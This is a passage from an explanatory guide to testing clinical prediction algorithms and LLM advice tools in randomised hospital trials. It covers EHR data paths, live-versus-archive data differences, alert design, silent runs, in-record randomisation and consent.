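With five wards per group, researchers have only ten wards from which to estimate how much wards differ. Standard methods treat that estimate as exact, which makes confidence intervals too narrow and false positives too common. A small-sample correction widens the interval according to the number of wards, regardless of how many patients they contain. In a simple comparison of ward averages, it replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.31 for ten wards and 4.30 for four.

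Chance can also produce unbalanced groups. If four of ten hospitals are teaching hospitals and researchers randomly assign five to each group, one group will get at least three of the four more than half the time. Researchers can instead randomise separately within each type of hospital, or list every possible split, discard the unbalanced ones and draw from the rest. Tan and colleagues balanced their groups by region, council, type of facility and number of patients. Even so, the control facilities were better equipped to treat children, scoring 65% against 56% on a standard assessment.

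More clusters don't guarantee balance either. The Kenyan trial randomised 103 clinicians, but 329 of 353 patients at one clinic saw a clinician with the LLM, and 585 of 675 at another saw one without it. This may help explain why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the LLM (2.2% against 2.0%), while the estimate adjusted for clinic and clinician favoured it. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have made the result less dependent on that adjustment.

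## How do live records reach the algorithm, and how does its advice reach the clinician?

Every sample-size calculation assumes that the advice arrives while clinicians can still act on it. Its timing depends on the data path, the chain of systems that carries a measurement from the patient to the algorithm and the advice back to a screen. The data path also limits what data the algorithm receives, often to less than its developers had when they built it.

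### One blood test, step by step

Consider again the hypothetical 70-year-old woman who develops an infection two days after bowel surgery. Her white-cell count might lead to a warning like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A nurse takes the blood sample |
| 2:00 | The laboratory finishes the count and files the result in its own software |
| 2:01 | The laboratory software sends the result to the EHR in a message |
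| 2:03 | The algorithm's program receives the result and computes the features, which are the model's inputs, such as the highest white-cell count in the past 24 hours |
| 2:15 | The model makes its next scheduled run and estimates a 34% risk of sepsis |
| 2:15 | The program compares this with the threshold of 30% and triggers a warning |
| 2:25 | The nurse opens the patient's record and sees the warning |
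| 2:26 | The nurse clicks "will call the doctor", and the EHR stores the response and its time |

The warning takes 85 minutes to reach the nurse. The laboratory accounts for 60 of them, so faster software could save only 25.

These times are invented, but published reports give figures for some of the steps. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* describes software that predicts when an operation will end. The average delay between a clinician's entry and its use in a prediction was 3.2 minutes for drugs and 2.7 minutes for charted measurements.

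On average, a new result waits half the interval between the algorithm's runs, which is 30 minutes if it runs hourly and 12 hours if it runs daily. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, Duke University's Sepsis Watch checked every five minutes for patients who met the criteria for sepsis and updated its risk scores every hour.

The last delay is the time until a clinician sees the alert. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* why COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis algorithm, alerts nurses. Nurses open records often, whereas an emergency doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would see the alert only on opening the right patient's record.

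A long total delay can make good advice useless. If the algorithm reads a copy of the record that the hospital makes every midnight, the woman's 2 a.m. result waits 22 hours, and the doctors on the morning round will already have seen it. At the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the newer Epic model's median lead over clinicians was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. An extra delay of 90 minutes would eliminate the shortest of these leads, and eight hours would eliminate all of them.

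An eight-hour delay in the data can be acceptable for a less urgent decision. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of Michigan model that estimates once a day whether a patient will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Its live data could be up to eight hours old because nurses may enter non-urgent information at any time during their shift, which typically lasts eight hours.

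### Four ways to connect an algorithm

A hospital can use a model that its record vendor hosts, or connect its own through standards from HL7, an organisation that defines formats for exchanging health data. The main HL7 standards are version 2 messages, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) and Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Hooks.

| Route | What it supplies in real time | What it does not supply |
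|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by the record vendor | Scores calculated and displayed within the record system | An easy way to run the hospital's own model |
| HL7 version 2 messages | News of an event, such as a new result or a change of ward | The patient's earlier history, or a place to display advice |
| FHIR | The current value of an item when a program requests it | Notice of a change, unless the program keeps checking or the system supports notifications |
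| CDS Hooks | A call to an outside service at a set point in the clinician's work, and a format for its reply | Any call while nobody is using the record |

A vendor's model is the easiest to switch on, but it may not be accurate locally. Patel and colleagues explain that Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals, and that customers can use them as delivered or adapt them to local data. In outside tests, Epic's deterioration index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 the company had reported. But its end-of-life index scored 0.76 against a reported 0.89, and its model for missed appointments scored 0.62 against a reported 0.77.

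HL7 version 2 is the older messaging standard. A message with the woman's white-cell count contains a code for the test, the value, the units, the normal range and a status such as preliminary, final or corrected. If the laboratory corrects the value, it sends a second message, and the algorithm's program has to replace the first. The program must also store past messages if the model uses the change in the count since yesterday.

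With FHIR, a program sends a request such as "the latest white-cell count for this patient" and gets the answer in a standard format. Hospitals often have to combine FHIR with other methods, as in the CONCERN early-warning trial, which Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues describe in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. FHIR requests, supplemented at one site by Epic's own web services, transfer data from the EHR to a separate scoring program. The program calculates the patient's risk from patterns in the nurses' records, such as how often they write notes, and sends the score back through a different web service. The EHR then displays the score as a coloured icon in the patient list.

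*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system that Stanford built for models its own researchers develop. A clinician's click, such as signing an order for a blood test, sets off a hidden alert in the EHR. The alert calls a program in the hospital's cloud account. The program requests the patient's current data, runs the model, and either shows the prediction on the screen or only stores it. A timer can also start the program, for example every 15 minutes for all the patients on a ward. Cloud computing for 12 models cost less than $300 over five weeks. Staff cost more, because the system needs data scientists, software engineers, EHR specialists and network security experts.

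CDS Hooks standardises this kind of call and works alongside FHIR. MITRE's *CDS Hooks*, an introduction for researchers, explains that FHIR provides the data format, while CDS Hooks provides the trigger and a way to deliver the advice. A "hook" is an event in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart. HL7's *Order Sign* defines a hook that occurs when a clinician is ready to sign an order.

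When a doctor is about to sign an order for a blood thinner, an EHR that uses HL7's *CDS Hooks* standard can send an outside service the patient's identifier, the draft order and any data the service requested in advance, such as the latest kidney test. The service returns a card with a summary of under 140 characters, a level of urgency and sometimes buttons that change the order. The doctor might read "Reduced kidney function: consider a lower dose" and accept the new dose with one click. *CDS Hooks* says that services should respond in about half a second. Sending the data with the call saves time, but the EHR can also give the service a short-lived key to request more through FHIR.

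Some details of the standard affect what a trial can conclude:

- The service may use only data that the current user is allowed to see, so the same patient could get different scores when a nurse and a doctor open the record.
- The EHR decides whether to display a card, so the service's log does not prove that anyone saw it.
- The feedback message can report that a clinician accepted or overrode a card, but it has no value for a card that the clinician ignored.

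HL7 added feedback and override reasons in version 2.0 of CDS Hooks, according to its *Change Log*, so an EHR that supports only version 1.0 can't use them to report responses. HL7 still labels version 2.0.1 a standard for trial use. On 24 November, HL7 was preparing version 3.0.0, according to its *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026). Most of that version will be normative, meaning that HL7 considers those parts stable.

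A hospital can combine the routes. If the woman's result arrives at 2 a.m. when nobody has her record open, no hook would fire. A message feed or timer could still run the sepsis model, and a hook could fetch the stored warning when the nurse opens the record at 2:25.

### Why live data differ from the archive

Researchers usually build a model from a research database, which holds a cleaned and reorganised copy of the hospital's records. At Michigan, new data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so Ötles and colleagues built a second, faster path for live predictions. The two paths can give different values for the same patient on the same day.

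Timing causes many of the differences. A nurse may take the woman's pulse at 2:00, enter it at 4:30 and timestamp it 2:00. The archive then shows a 2:00 measurement that no algorithm could have read at 2:15. Laboratory results pose the same problem because each has several timestamps. If developers use the time of the blood sample, their model gets the woman's white-cell count at 1:00, an hour before anyone knew it.

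Entries also change after staff make them. At Michigan, the start and end dates of drug treatments changed as doctors revised their plans, laboratory tests changed name when a first result led to further testing, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The researchers switched from drug orders, which doctors often cancel or change, to records of drugs actually given. These records come later but are more stable.

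Differences in units can be more dangerous. A creatinine level of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, a normal result for kidney function, equals 88 micromoles per litre. If a model built for milligrams per decilitre receives the number 88, its input for a healthy patient will indicate impossibly severe kidney failure.

Some information doesn't exist until the patient has left. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* describes a model for emergency departments. The research version used diagnosis codes from the visit, but professional coders added some of these several days later, so the team removed the codes before launch. Front-line staff began using the model 15 months after the first discussions.

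Such codes can inflate a model's results on archived data. Suppose a sepsis model flags patients who have either abnormal vital signs or a diagnosis code for infection. Of 100 patients with sepsis, 40 have abnormal vital signs in time and another 35 have only the code. The model flags 75 of them in the archive but only 40 on the ward, where nobody has assigned the codes yet.

Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, measured a less extreme case at a London hospital trust. They built two models to predict which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery. The smaller model used 31 routine items, such as age, laboratory results and the expected length of the operation, while the larger used 38, including information from booking and pre-surgery assessment forms. These forms were 85–95% complete in the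 archive but 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet filled in the rest.

The researchers scored both models on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the patients who needed intensive care above the others. The larger model scored higher on archived data (0.78 against 0.74) but lower in a silent run the day before surgery (0.59 against 0.62), so choosing by the archived data alone would have meant choosing the wrong model. The hospital's existing method, which relied on staff recording the planned destination, also did better on archived data. It identified 80% of the patients who went to intensive care when the researchers read the completed records, but 61% when they read the records a day before surgery. That was still more than either model identified, though a larger share of the patients it flagged did not go to intensive care.

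The silent run covered only 710 operations over three weeks, so chance could explain the small difference between the two models. Average precision also fell because only 11% of the live patients went to intensive care, compared with 17% in the archive, and it tends to be lower when fewer patients have the outcome. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell less, from 0.92 to 0.88 for the larger model and from 0.91 to 0.88 for the smaller.

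Ötles and colleagues separated the effect of the data path from changes in patients and care. They ran the Michigan model live for a year, then extracted the same patients' data from the research database and ran it again. The AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's archived data, 0.767 live, and 0.783 on the archived data for the live year. The total fall therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

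0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The first part is the change between years, which slightly helped the model. The second is the loss from using live instead of archived data for the same patients. Both are small, and chance could explain them. Of the model's 8,070 features, 20% differed between the live and archived data on more than 1% of patient-days. Most of these differences had little effect because the model gave those features little weight. The patient's drug history mattered more. In the first half of the live year, replacing the live drug history with the archived one raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

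Failures in the data path caused the largest errors. The live system failed to run on 10 days. For 46 patients, the live and archived risk scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of these patients had been in hospital during many of the failures.

At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. All 12 did worse on live data than on archived data, with AUROC falling by 0.01 to 0.08, or about 0.05 on average. The archived tests dated from 2015 to 2021 and the live ones from early 2023, so changes in patients or care may explain some of the fall.

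A model need not perform worse on live records than on past data. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, used the Stanford system to run a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. During the study, an EHR update changed drug names, and the laboratory expanded the test to cover more genes. The AUROC was still 0.77 live, compared with 0.76 on past data. However, the live sample was small and the confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.87, so a sizeable fall remains possible.

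Because of these differences, researchers who reconstruct the control group's triggers from the archive will flag some patients the live algorithm would have missed and miss some it would have flagged. The shown group's triggers come from live data, so the two groups would no longer be comparable. The system therefore needs to store each withheld recommendation, along with the inputs used, when the algorithm produces it.

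### Pop-ups, icons, lists and messages

Designers have to choose who sees the algorithm's advice and how. In their review, Amusa and colleagues distinguish five forms of display and give response figures for some of them, but the studies differ too much to show which form works best.

An interruptive pop-up stops clinicians from continuing until they respond. It is hard to miss and leaves a record of the response, but clinicians soon tire of it. Nurses ignored the Duke alert 86% of the time, and the review cites override rates of 49% to 96% in other studies. An override can be correct, because many alerts are false or arrive after treatment has begun.

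COMPOSER's alerts got a much better response. Boussina and colleagues report that nurses closed only 5.9% of them without responding, and in over half of cases chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". This may be because the alerts were rare, at 1.65 per nurse per month. The algorithm limits them by labelling unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm.

A click is only a process measure. In the San Diego study's statistical model, a typical 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse promised to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The difference doesn't show how much time the notification saved, because nurses would also choose it for patients who looked more obviously infected, and doctors treat those patients sooner anyway.

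A passive icon displays the risk without interrupting anyone. CONCERN marks each patient green, yellow or red, or grey until there are 12 hours of data. Rossetti and colleagues set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. Double-clicking the icon opens a page that shows the reasons for the score and how it changed over 72 hours. The system can record that click, but if a nurse doesn't click, researchers can't tell whether the nurse saw the icon and judged the patient to be safe, or never looked. They therefore learn less about why advice failed from a trial of passive advice than from a trial of pop-ups.

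A worklist ranks patients for staff to work through. It suits tasks that can wait an hour or two, and it is useful when staff can't see every patient. Amusa and colleagues describe one that shows hospital pharmacists which patients are most at risk of harm from their drugs, but their review found little evidence on patient outcomes. A worklist helps only if someone has time to act on it, as the Duke readmission model showed.

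An alert with a linked order set includes a box that opens ready-made sepsis orders, so the doctor does not have to find the blood culture, antibiotic and fluids separately. This makes the advice easier to follow, whether or not it is right. The review gives no response rate for alerts with linked order sets.

Finally, the system can send a message to a team. In one surgical intensive care unit, an alert let nurses page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together. The average time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6, but this was a small before-and-after study, and the extra staff at the bedside may have reduced the delay more than the prediction did.

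Advice in the right form must also reach the person making the decision. Kim and colleagues found that a nurse or other supporting clinician usually placed the order for the genetic test, so a pop-up shown when the order was placed would have missed the senior doctor who had decided on it. The researchers instead collected the doctors' own predictions by email. They also showed the model's estimates to other specialists in cases where the model and a doctor had disagreed. These specialists changed their own estimates in only 20% of cases, and never enough to reverse the prediction.

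### What language models add

An LLM can read the notes, letters and reports that many prediction models leave out, and these can contain decisive information. One of the Stanford specialists reviewed cases in which the model and the doctors strongly disagreed. Some of the disagreements arose because earlier genetic results appeared only in free text or in records from other hospitals, which the model could not read.

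Doctors often finish a free-text note after they have decided what to do. The archived note may include "started antibiotics for suspected sepsis", when at the moment of decision it contained only "feverish, reviewing". Testing an LLM on the archived note would show it the decision it was supposed to advise on. The Kenyan trial avoided this because the LLM commented on notes while clinicians were still writing them.

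If the LLM runs on an outside provider's computers, the hospital may need to remove names, addresses and record numbers before sending the text, depending on its contract and the law. This is difficult in free text because the software has to distinguish a patient called Parkinson from a patient with Parkinson's disease. Deleting dates can also remove the fact that a fever began two days after surgery, so replacing them with intervals is better. A hospital can avoid sending the text outside by running the model itself. Stanford kept the data for its much smaller models within its own network.

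Response time limits where an LLM can be used. If an LLM takes ten seconds to write a comment, it far exceeds the CDS Hooks target of half a second, and a doctor who is signing an order is unlikely to wait. The system can instead start the LLM when the doctor saves a note and display the comment when it is ready. But if the doctor adds a new symptom before the comment appears, the comment will be based on an outdated note.

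Cost depends mainly on how often the system calls the LLM. If each call costs three cents, a clinic network with 1,000 daily visits would spend $30 a day on one call per visit. Calling every 15 minutes for each of 500 hospital patients would take 48,000 calls and cost $1,440 a day. Calling only when there is a new note or result would cost far less. The control group's calls also cost money, because the system has to produce the advice that it withholds.

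A hospital that uses an outside provider also depends on it to keep the service running and the model unchanged. During an outage, one group gets no advice and no recommendations are stored for the other. If the provider changes the model during the trial, the trial has tested two tools. The hospital can control the version by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but it then has to supply the hardware and staff.

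## What must work before the first patient is randomised?

Before a trial starts, the hospital has to test the algorithm in a silent run and test the software that controls who sees the algorithm's advice. Silent runs still lack guidance, which a research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

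### How to conduct a silent run

The team should set the pass marks first, because they may be tempted to be lenient with a tool that took a year to build. They will usually need more than one. Kwong and colleagues set the threshold of their kidney ultrasound model to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, because a missed blockage does the most harm. In the first silent run, the faulty model caught 100% of them, but only because it flagged every kidney, so it would have passed a test that counted only missed cases.

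Some targets should concern workload. *Accelerating health system innovation*, which describes Duke University's process, lists the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one. The researchers running ADAPT, a trial on treating opioid addiction in emergency departments, chose their alert threshold partly with workload in mind. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* explains that they preferred having few false alarms to catching every patient, because staff had limited time to check alerts. They used simple rules, such as flagging anyone who got an overdose antidote before arrival, to catch some of the patients the model missed.

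During the run, the team checks the inputs first. The system saves the data the algorithm received for each patient, and the team later extracts the same items from the archive and investigates any differences. The team then feeds the saved inputs to a separate copy of the model outside the record system. Its scores should match the live scores exactly, so any difference means the software has a fault.

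Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, found such a fault before launching PRECISE, a trial at six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Georgia. Its algorithm sorts patients with suspected infection into four groups by their vital signs. One group may do better with a balanced salt solution than with ordinary saline, and the trial tests an alert that suggests the switch. The researchers compared live and offline results for 25 patients. Four had missing vital signs, which the record system had replaced with zeros, so the algorithm could have sorted patients using false values, such as a pulse of zero. The researchers changed the rules to skip patients with missing vital signs and checked 25 more, whose live and offline results all matched.

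Twenty-five matches are only modest evidence. If a random sample of n patients contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 12% for 25 patients and 1% for 300. The team should also add awkward cases, such as corrected laboratory results, because a random sample may contain none.

The team then counts triggers per day and per clinician, and checks accuracy overall and by subgroup. Finally, clinicians review a sample of records, including some from patients for whom the algorithm did not trigger, to find cases it missed. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* compared software with human reviewers on 884 clinical notes during a three-month silent run. The software and the reviewers agreed on the severity of the reaction in 62% of notes and on its cause in 87%.

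### A silent run in Philadelphia

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report a 90-day silent run in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, the algorithm estimated each patient's risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube. The researchers used a threshold at which the algorithm had caught 80% of events in older records.

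| | Archive, 2021–22 | Silent run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events with an alert 1 to 24 hours before | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Admissions with alerts in which an alert preceded the first event | 11% | 12% |

The fall from 80% to 73% could be due to chance, as there were only 99 events. The unit's existing rule-based tool caught 39% of the same events. But only 1 in 25 of the new algorithm's alerts came 1 to 24 hours before an event, which the researchers accept may be too few for a pop-up that interrupts staff.

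A manager also can't use the alert rate of 0.21 to work out how many alerts the unit would get on a given day. The rate is an average over admissions, so a patient who stayed two days counts as much as one who stayed two months.

The algorithm caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so a large gap remains possible, although the researchers describe the algorithm as fair because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A pass mark for subgroups should set the largest acceptable gap, and the run should last long enough to detect it.

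The run also tested the software. Nearly all rounds of predictions finished within 15 minutes, but 18 took more than 30, by which time the next was due. Some requests for data failed, and the program used the last stored values, if there were any. This lets it keep producing scores, but old values may make a patient who is getting worse look stable, so the log should mark every score based on them. A version of the model with 12 inputs instead of 550 has fewer inputs that can fail, and it caught 69% of events, which was not significantly worse than the full model.

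When a silent run fails, the team should fix the fault and repeat the run on new patients. Kwong and colleagues first suspected that their patients had changed, but adjusting for age and which kidney was affected barely helped. Converting the image files raised the AUROC to 0.85, and the retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent run. Corbin and colleagues, who built the Stanford system, recommend basing the final launch decision on results from silent runs rather than from the archive.

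### Building the random draw into the record

In a trial that randomises patients, the software has to do the following:

1. At each trigger, check whether the patient is eligible, using the same rule for both groups.
2. At the first eligible trigger, make the random draw and save the result under the patient's permanent number.
3. At later triggers, look up the saved result instead of drawing again.
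4. Display the advice or withhold it, and store it in both cases.
5. Log what appeared on the screen, who saw it and when.

Saving the random assignment under the patient's permanent number keeps patients in the same group when they move or return. If the software saves it under the number of the hospital stay, a readmitted patient is randomised again and has an even chance of changing groups. If it saves nothing and randomises whenever someone opens the record, the advice may appear once and be gone an hour later. In a cluster trial, the software instead looks up the assignment of the ward or clinician, and saves which cluster the patient belonged to at the first trigger.

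Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, describe a program that randomises patients inside Epic's software. The University of California, San Francisco, built it, and UCLA tested it on an alert against repeating a blood sugar test, HbA1c, within 30 days. When a doctor began such an order, the program enrolled the patient and assigned them to a group, which they kept if they came back. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients whose alert was shown, and 104 for the 161 control patients, whose alert was withheld. Doctors left many orders unsigned even without the alert, so if the program had not recorded when the alert would have appeared for control patients, the researchers might have credited the alert with all the orders that doctors abandoned after seeing it.

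Epic's standard tool can only do simple randomisation, like tossing a coin for each patient. This is enough for a large trial such as PRECISE, where it gave groups of 982 and 1,030, but a small trial can end up unbalanced. The California program randomises patients in blocks of four, six or eight, assigns half of each block to each group, and varies the block size so that staff can't predict the next assignment. It does this separately for patients of different ages and blood sugar levels. Installing the program and running the first trial took about 340 hours of UCLA staff time.

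The log should keep the advice, its display, the clinician's response and the resulting care as separate entries. For two hypothetical patients in a sepsis trial, it might contain:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| First trigger | 02:15 | 04:40 |
| Risk score | 34% | 41% |
| Model version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Stored advice | Assess for sepsis | Assess for sepsis |
| Group | Shown | Withheld |
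| Displayed | 02:25, to the ward nurse | Never |
| Response | "Will call the doctor", 02:26 | None |
| First antibiotic | 03:00 | 07:50 |

A doctor's response is a poor substitute for what the last row records. At UCLA, doctors clicked "lab still needed" 34 times but never signed the order in 16 of those cases.

Before launch, the team can test the software on invented patients. Morrison and colleagues created 15, including control patients, patients from the wrong group and patients who had moved to an ordinary ward. The alert appeared only for the two patients it was meant for.

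The team can also randomise patients for a few weeks while hiding the advice from everyone, which software companies call an A/A test. Both groups get the same care, so their size, age, number of triggers and outcomes should differ only by chance. The team can run a similar test more cheaply on past records. In *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, Furmaga, Reeder and colleagues (2025) used such records to test splitting patients by odd or even ID number.

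### When enrolment stops without warning

Software that passes every test can still stop working months later. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that tests a model for predicting autoimmune disease in people with a positive antinuclear antibody test. A positive result is hard to interpret because 14% to 27% of the general population test positive without having such a disease. Specialist appointments are also scarce.

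Clinicians do not see the Vanderbilt alert. When an eligible adult's positive result arrives, a hidden rule generates a random number and saves the patient's group in a report that only the research team can open. In the intervention group, the team reads the risk score and, if it is 20% or more, messages the doctor who ordered the test to offer a faster specialist appointment. In the control group, the system calculates the score but nobody acts on it. The main outcome is time to diagnosis. The trial was still under way when the trial report was published.

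Between June 2023 and early December 2024, the system assessed 3,961 people and randomised 2,105. Of the 1,020 people in the intervention group, 237 had high scores and 176 went on to see a specialist.

On 19 December 2023, the daily report contained no new patients. Part of the laboratory machine had broken, so an outside laboratory was measuring the antibody level. It returned the results as PDFs, which the hidden rule could not read, and the team randomised 305 people by hand over about eight weeks. In April 2024, the laboratory moved and the test was given a new name and identifier. The rule no longer matched it, which affected another 82 people.

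The team noticed both faults in the daily report and began randomising by hand the same day. At the rate of the first failure, a team that checked only once a month could have missed about 160 people. The researchers now meet the laboratory's director every quarter to hear about planned changes.

They also read the chart of everyone the system had randomised and excluded some patients, such as those who had already seen a specialist elsewhere. Such late exclusions are safe only if staff apply the same rules to both groups and use facts from before randomisation. Ideally, the person reading the chart does not know the patient's group.

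### When doctors have to agree

The Vanderbilt system enrols patients without asking their doctors. THIRST, a trial at University College London Hospitals, needed a doctor's agreement for each patient and enrolled far fewer. In patients with suspected heart failure, who often retain too much fluid, it compared drinking at most one litre a day with drinking freely. The record system found the patients, randomised them and showed the doctor which treatment to use. THIRST shows how much of a trial a record system can run, but it did not test an algorithm's advice, because the system chose each patient's treatment at random.

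*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which patients became eligible after a second dose of furosemide, a drug that removes fluid, within 48 hours of admission. This simple rule worked well, since 22 of the 23 enrolled patients had heart failure. A pop-up then asked the doctor to agree to randomisation by clicking "Yes", "No" or "Dismiss". If the doctor clicked "Dismiss", the pop-up could appear again.

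From May to November 2023, the system displayed 1,191 pop-up invitations to 216 clinicians for 145 eligible admissions. Doctors enrolled 23 patients, declined 28 and let the 48-hour limit pass for the other 94, so there were about 52 pop-ups per enrolled patient. Doctors typically also saw 28 unrelated alerts a day.

The researchers had tested the pop-up silently before launch, but doctors still got more alerts than expected. After 20 days, they returned it to silent mode for a month and changed it so that it no longer appeared when a doctor merely opened the patient's chart. The median number of alerts per patient fell from 12 to 6. A silent run should therefore count how often each clinician would see an alert, as well as how many patients would trigger one.

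The outcome data were also a problem. Over 48 hours, nurses recorded a median of 1,168 ml of drinks for patients told to limit their fluids and 650 ml for those told to drink freely. Chance could explain the difference, but the researchers suspect that nurses kept better records for the restricted group, which had a median of seven entries compared with four in the other group. Data on weight change were available for only 11 of the 23 patients. A silent run can reveal such gaps before the trial if the team tries to extract the outcomes as well as the algorithm's inputs.

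### When clinics change during the trial

NYU Langone Health in New York randomises versions of its alerts to find out which works best. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes two examples, one of which is an alert that reminded nurses to order flu vaccines. It appeared about 23 times per patient per day, and nurses accepted it 2% of the time. Many nurses wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature, so the team rewrote the text to say that they did not. In a five-week trial with about 2,000 patients per group, the alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day with the old text and 23.1 times with the new text.

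After this disappointing result, the team looked for a deeper problem and found that nurses who dismissed the alert did not realise it would return at their next entry. The team removed the "dismiss" button, and the rate fell to 8.4. It fell to 7.3 after they switched the alert off in places such as the recovery room and let nurses postpone it. Neither revision had a control group, because the researchers thought it unfair to keep nurses on a version they knew to be worse. The first fall is convincing anyway, because it was large and came right after the team removed the button that kept bringing the alert back. The share of patients vaccinated by discharge stayed at about 88% to 91%, so the changes reduced interruptions but did not increase vaccinations.

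The second alert reminded doctors to help patients stop smoking. The team randomised clinics to one of three messages, about payment, quality of care or hospital policy. Before the messages changed, doctors acted on 26% of alerts in the payment group and 21% in the quality group. In the first round after the change, they acted on 27% and 21%, with more than 7,000 alerts in each group. A simple test of the first-round figures alone would make the difference look conclusive.

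The researchers had not checked these earlier rates before the trial. An A/A test would have revealed the uneven groups at the start. The health system also reorganised its clinics during the study, and the data were supplied by department, although the trial had randomised clinics. When the researchers switched to a model that allowed for differences between clinics, they found no effect of wording, but the confidence intervals were wide, so one message could still be moderately better.

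### Faults that can spoil the comparison

The Kenyan trial at Penda Health gave clinicians separate logins so that only the intervention group could use the LLM. Agweyu and colleagues report that a configuration error temporarily switched it on for some control clinicians, causing 45 protocol violations (0.4% of recruited visits) before the team corrected it. These violations affected about 1% of the control group, too few to hide a real effect. A daily search of the log for control patients whose advice appeared on a screen would catch such an error. Those patients still belong in the control group in the intention-to-treat analysis.

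**Outages.** If the algorithm stops for everyone, no patient triggers a recommendation and the trial only misses patients it could have enrolled. A display failure while the algorithm keeps running is worse, because patients in the shown group are recorded as shown even though no clinician saw the advice. When required inputs are missing, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending the system. The program should also hide the advice and notify the technical staff whenever it can't find a patient's group assignment.

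**Duplicate alerts.** Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, which can suppress a later, more important one. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled muting for the newer Epic sepsis model, its AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms had suppressed alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The silent run should therefore use the same muting rule as the trial, and the system should still store the triggers it mutes.

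An upgrade to the record system can rename a test, move a button or reset a permission. The technical team can first install the upgrade on a copy of the system and run the invented patients through it again.

**Unannounced model changes.** Penda used a named release of OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept every version of its instructions to the model. A trial team can also send the same 50 invented notes to the model each morning and compare its recommendations rather than its wording, which may change from day to day without any update. Penda could have compared the green, yellow or red signals that showed how serious a problem was. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises teams to consider retesting a system after any change to the model, its instructions or the interface.

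### Before launch

| Who | What they confirm |
|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses who will get the advice | They understand it and have time to act on it |
| Clinical lead | The threshold and the recommended action are sensible |
| Data scientists | Live and offline scores match, and the silent run met its pass marks |
| Record system analysts | The draw, display and log work for the invented patients |
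| Laboratory and other data suppliers | They will give warning of new machines, test names or units |
| Statistician | The log contains everything the analysis needs, and the A/A test found no fault |
| Ethics committee | The plan for consent is acceptable |
| Safety lead | Someone can switch the tool off at any hour |

The team then freezes:

- the model, its settings and, for an LLM, its instructions
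- the inputs and the rule for missing values
- the threshold and the muting rule
- the wording of the advice and where it appears
- the eligibility rule and the method of randomisation
- the outcomes and the analysis plan
- the conditions for pausing or stopping the trial

If a fault forces a change to any of these, the team records the exact time so the statistician can analyse patients from before and after it separately.

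## Who must consent, and which rules apply?

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in American hospitals, must approve any trial before it starts. The committee decides whether the hospital may withhold a warning from a patient's clinicians and whether the patient must consent first.

A control patient who is developing sepsis may die if the record system withholds its warning from the bedside nurse. Showing warnings can also do harm, because a false alarm can lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need or take a doctor away from somebody sicker.

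Randomisation is fair to both groups if informed experts don't know which group will do better, a condition called equipoise. The uncertainty must be about the effect of showing the advice, which may be unknown even when the advice is accurate. A large trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system tested an alert for acute kidney injury. Mutter, Martin and colleagues (2019) argue in the trial's protocol, *Electronic Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury Amelioration (ELAIA-1)*, that equipoise existed because their earlier trial of 2,373 patients had found no benefit from alerting a single doctor. Equipoise can end during a trial, for example if another large trial finds a clear benefit.

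Equipoise is absent when an emergency has a proven treatment. For example, a very high potassium level can stop the heart, so laboratories phone such results to the ward, and a trial should not interfere with those calls.

### When a hidden warning signals immediate danger

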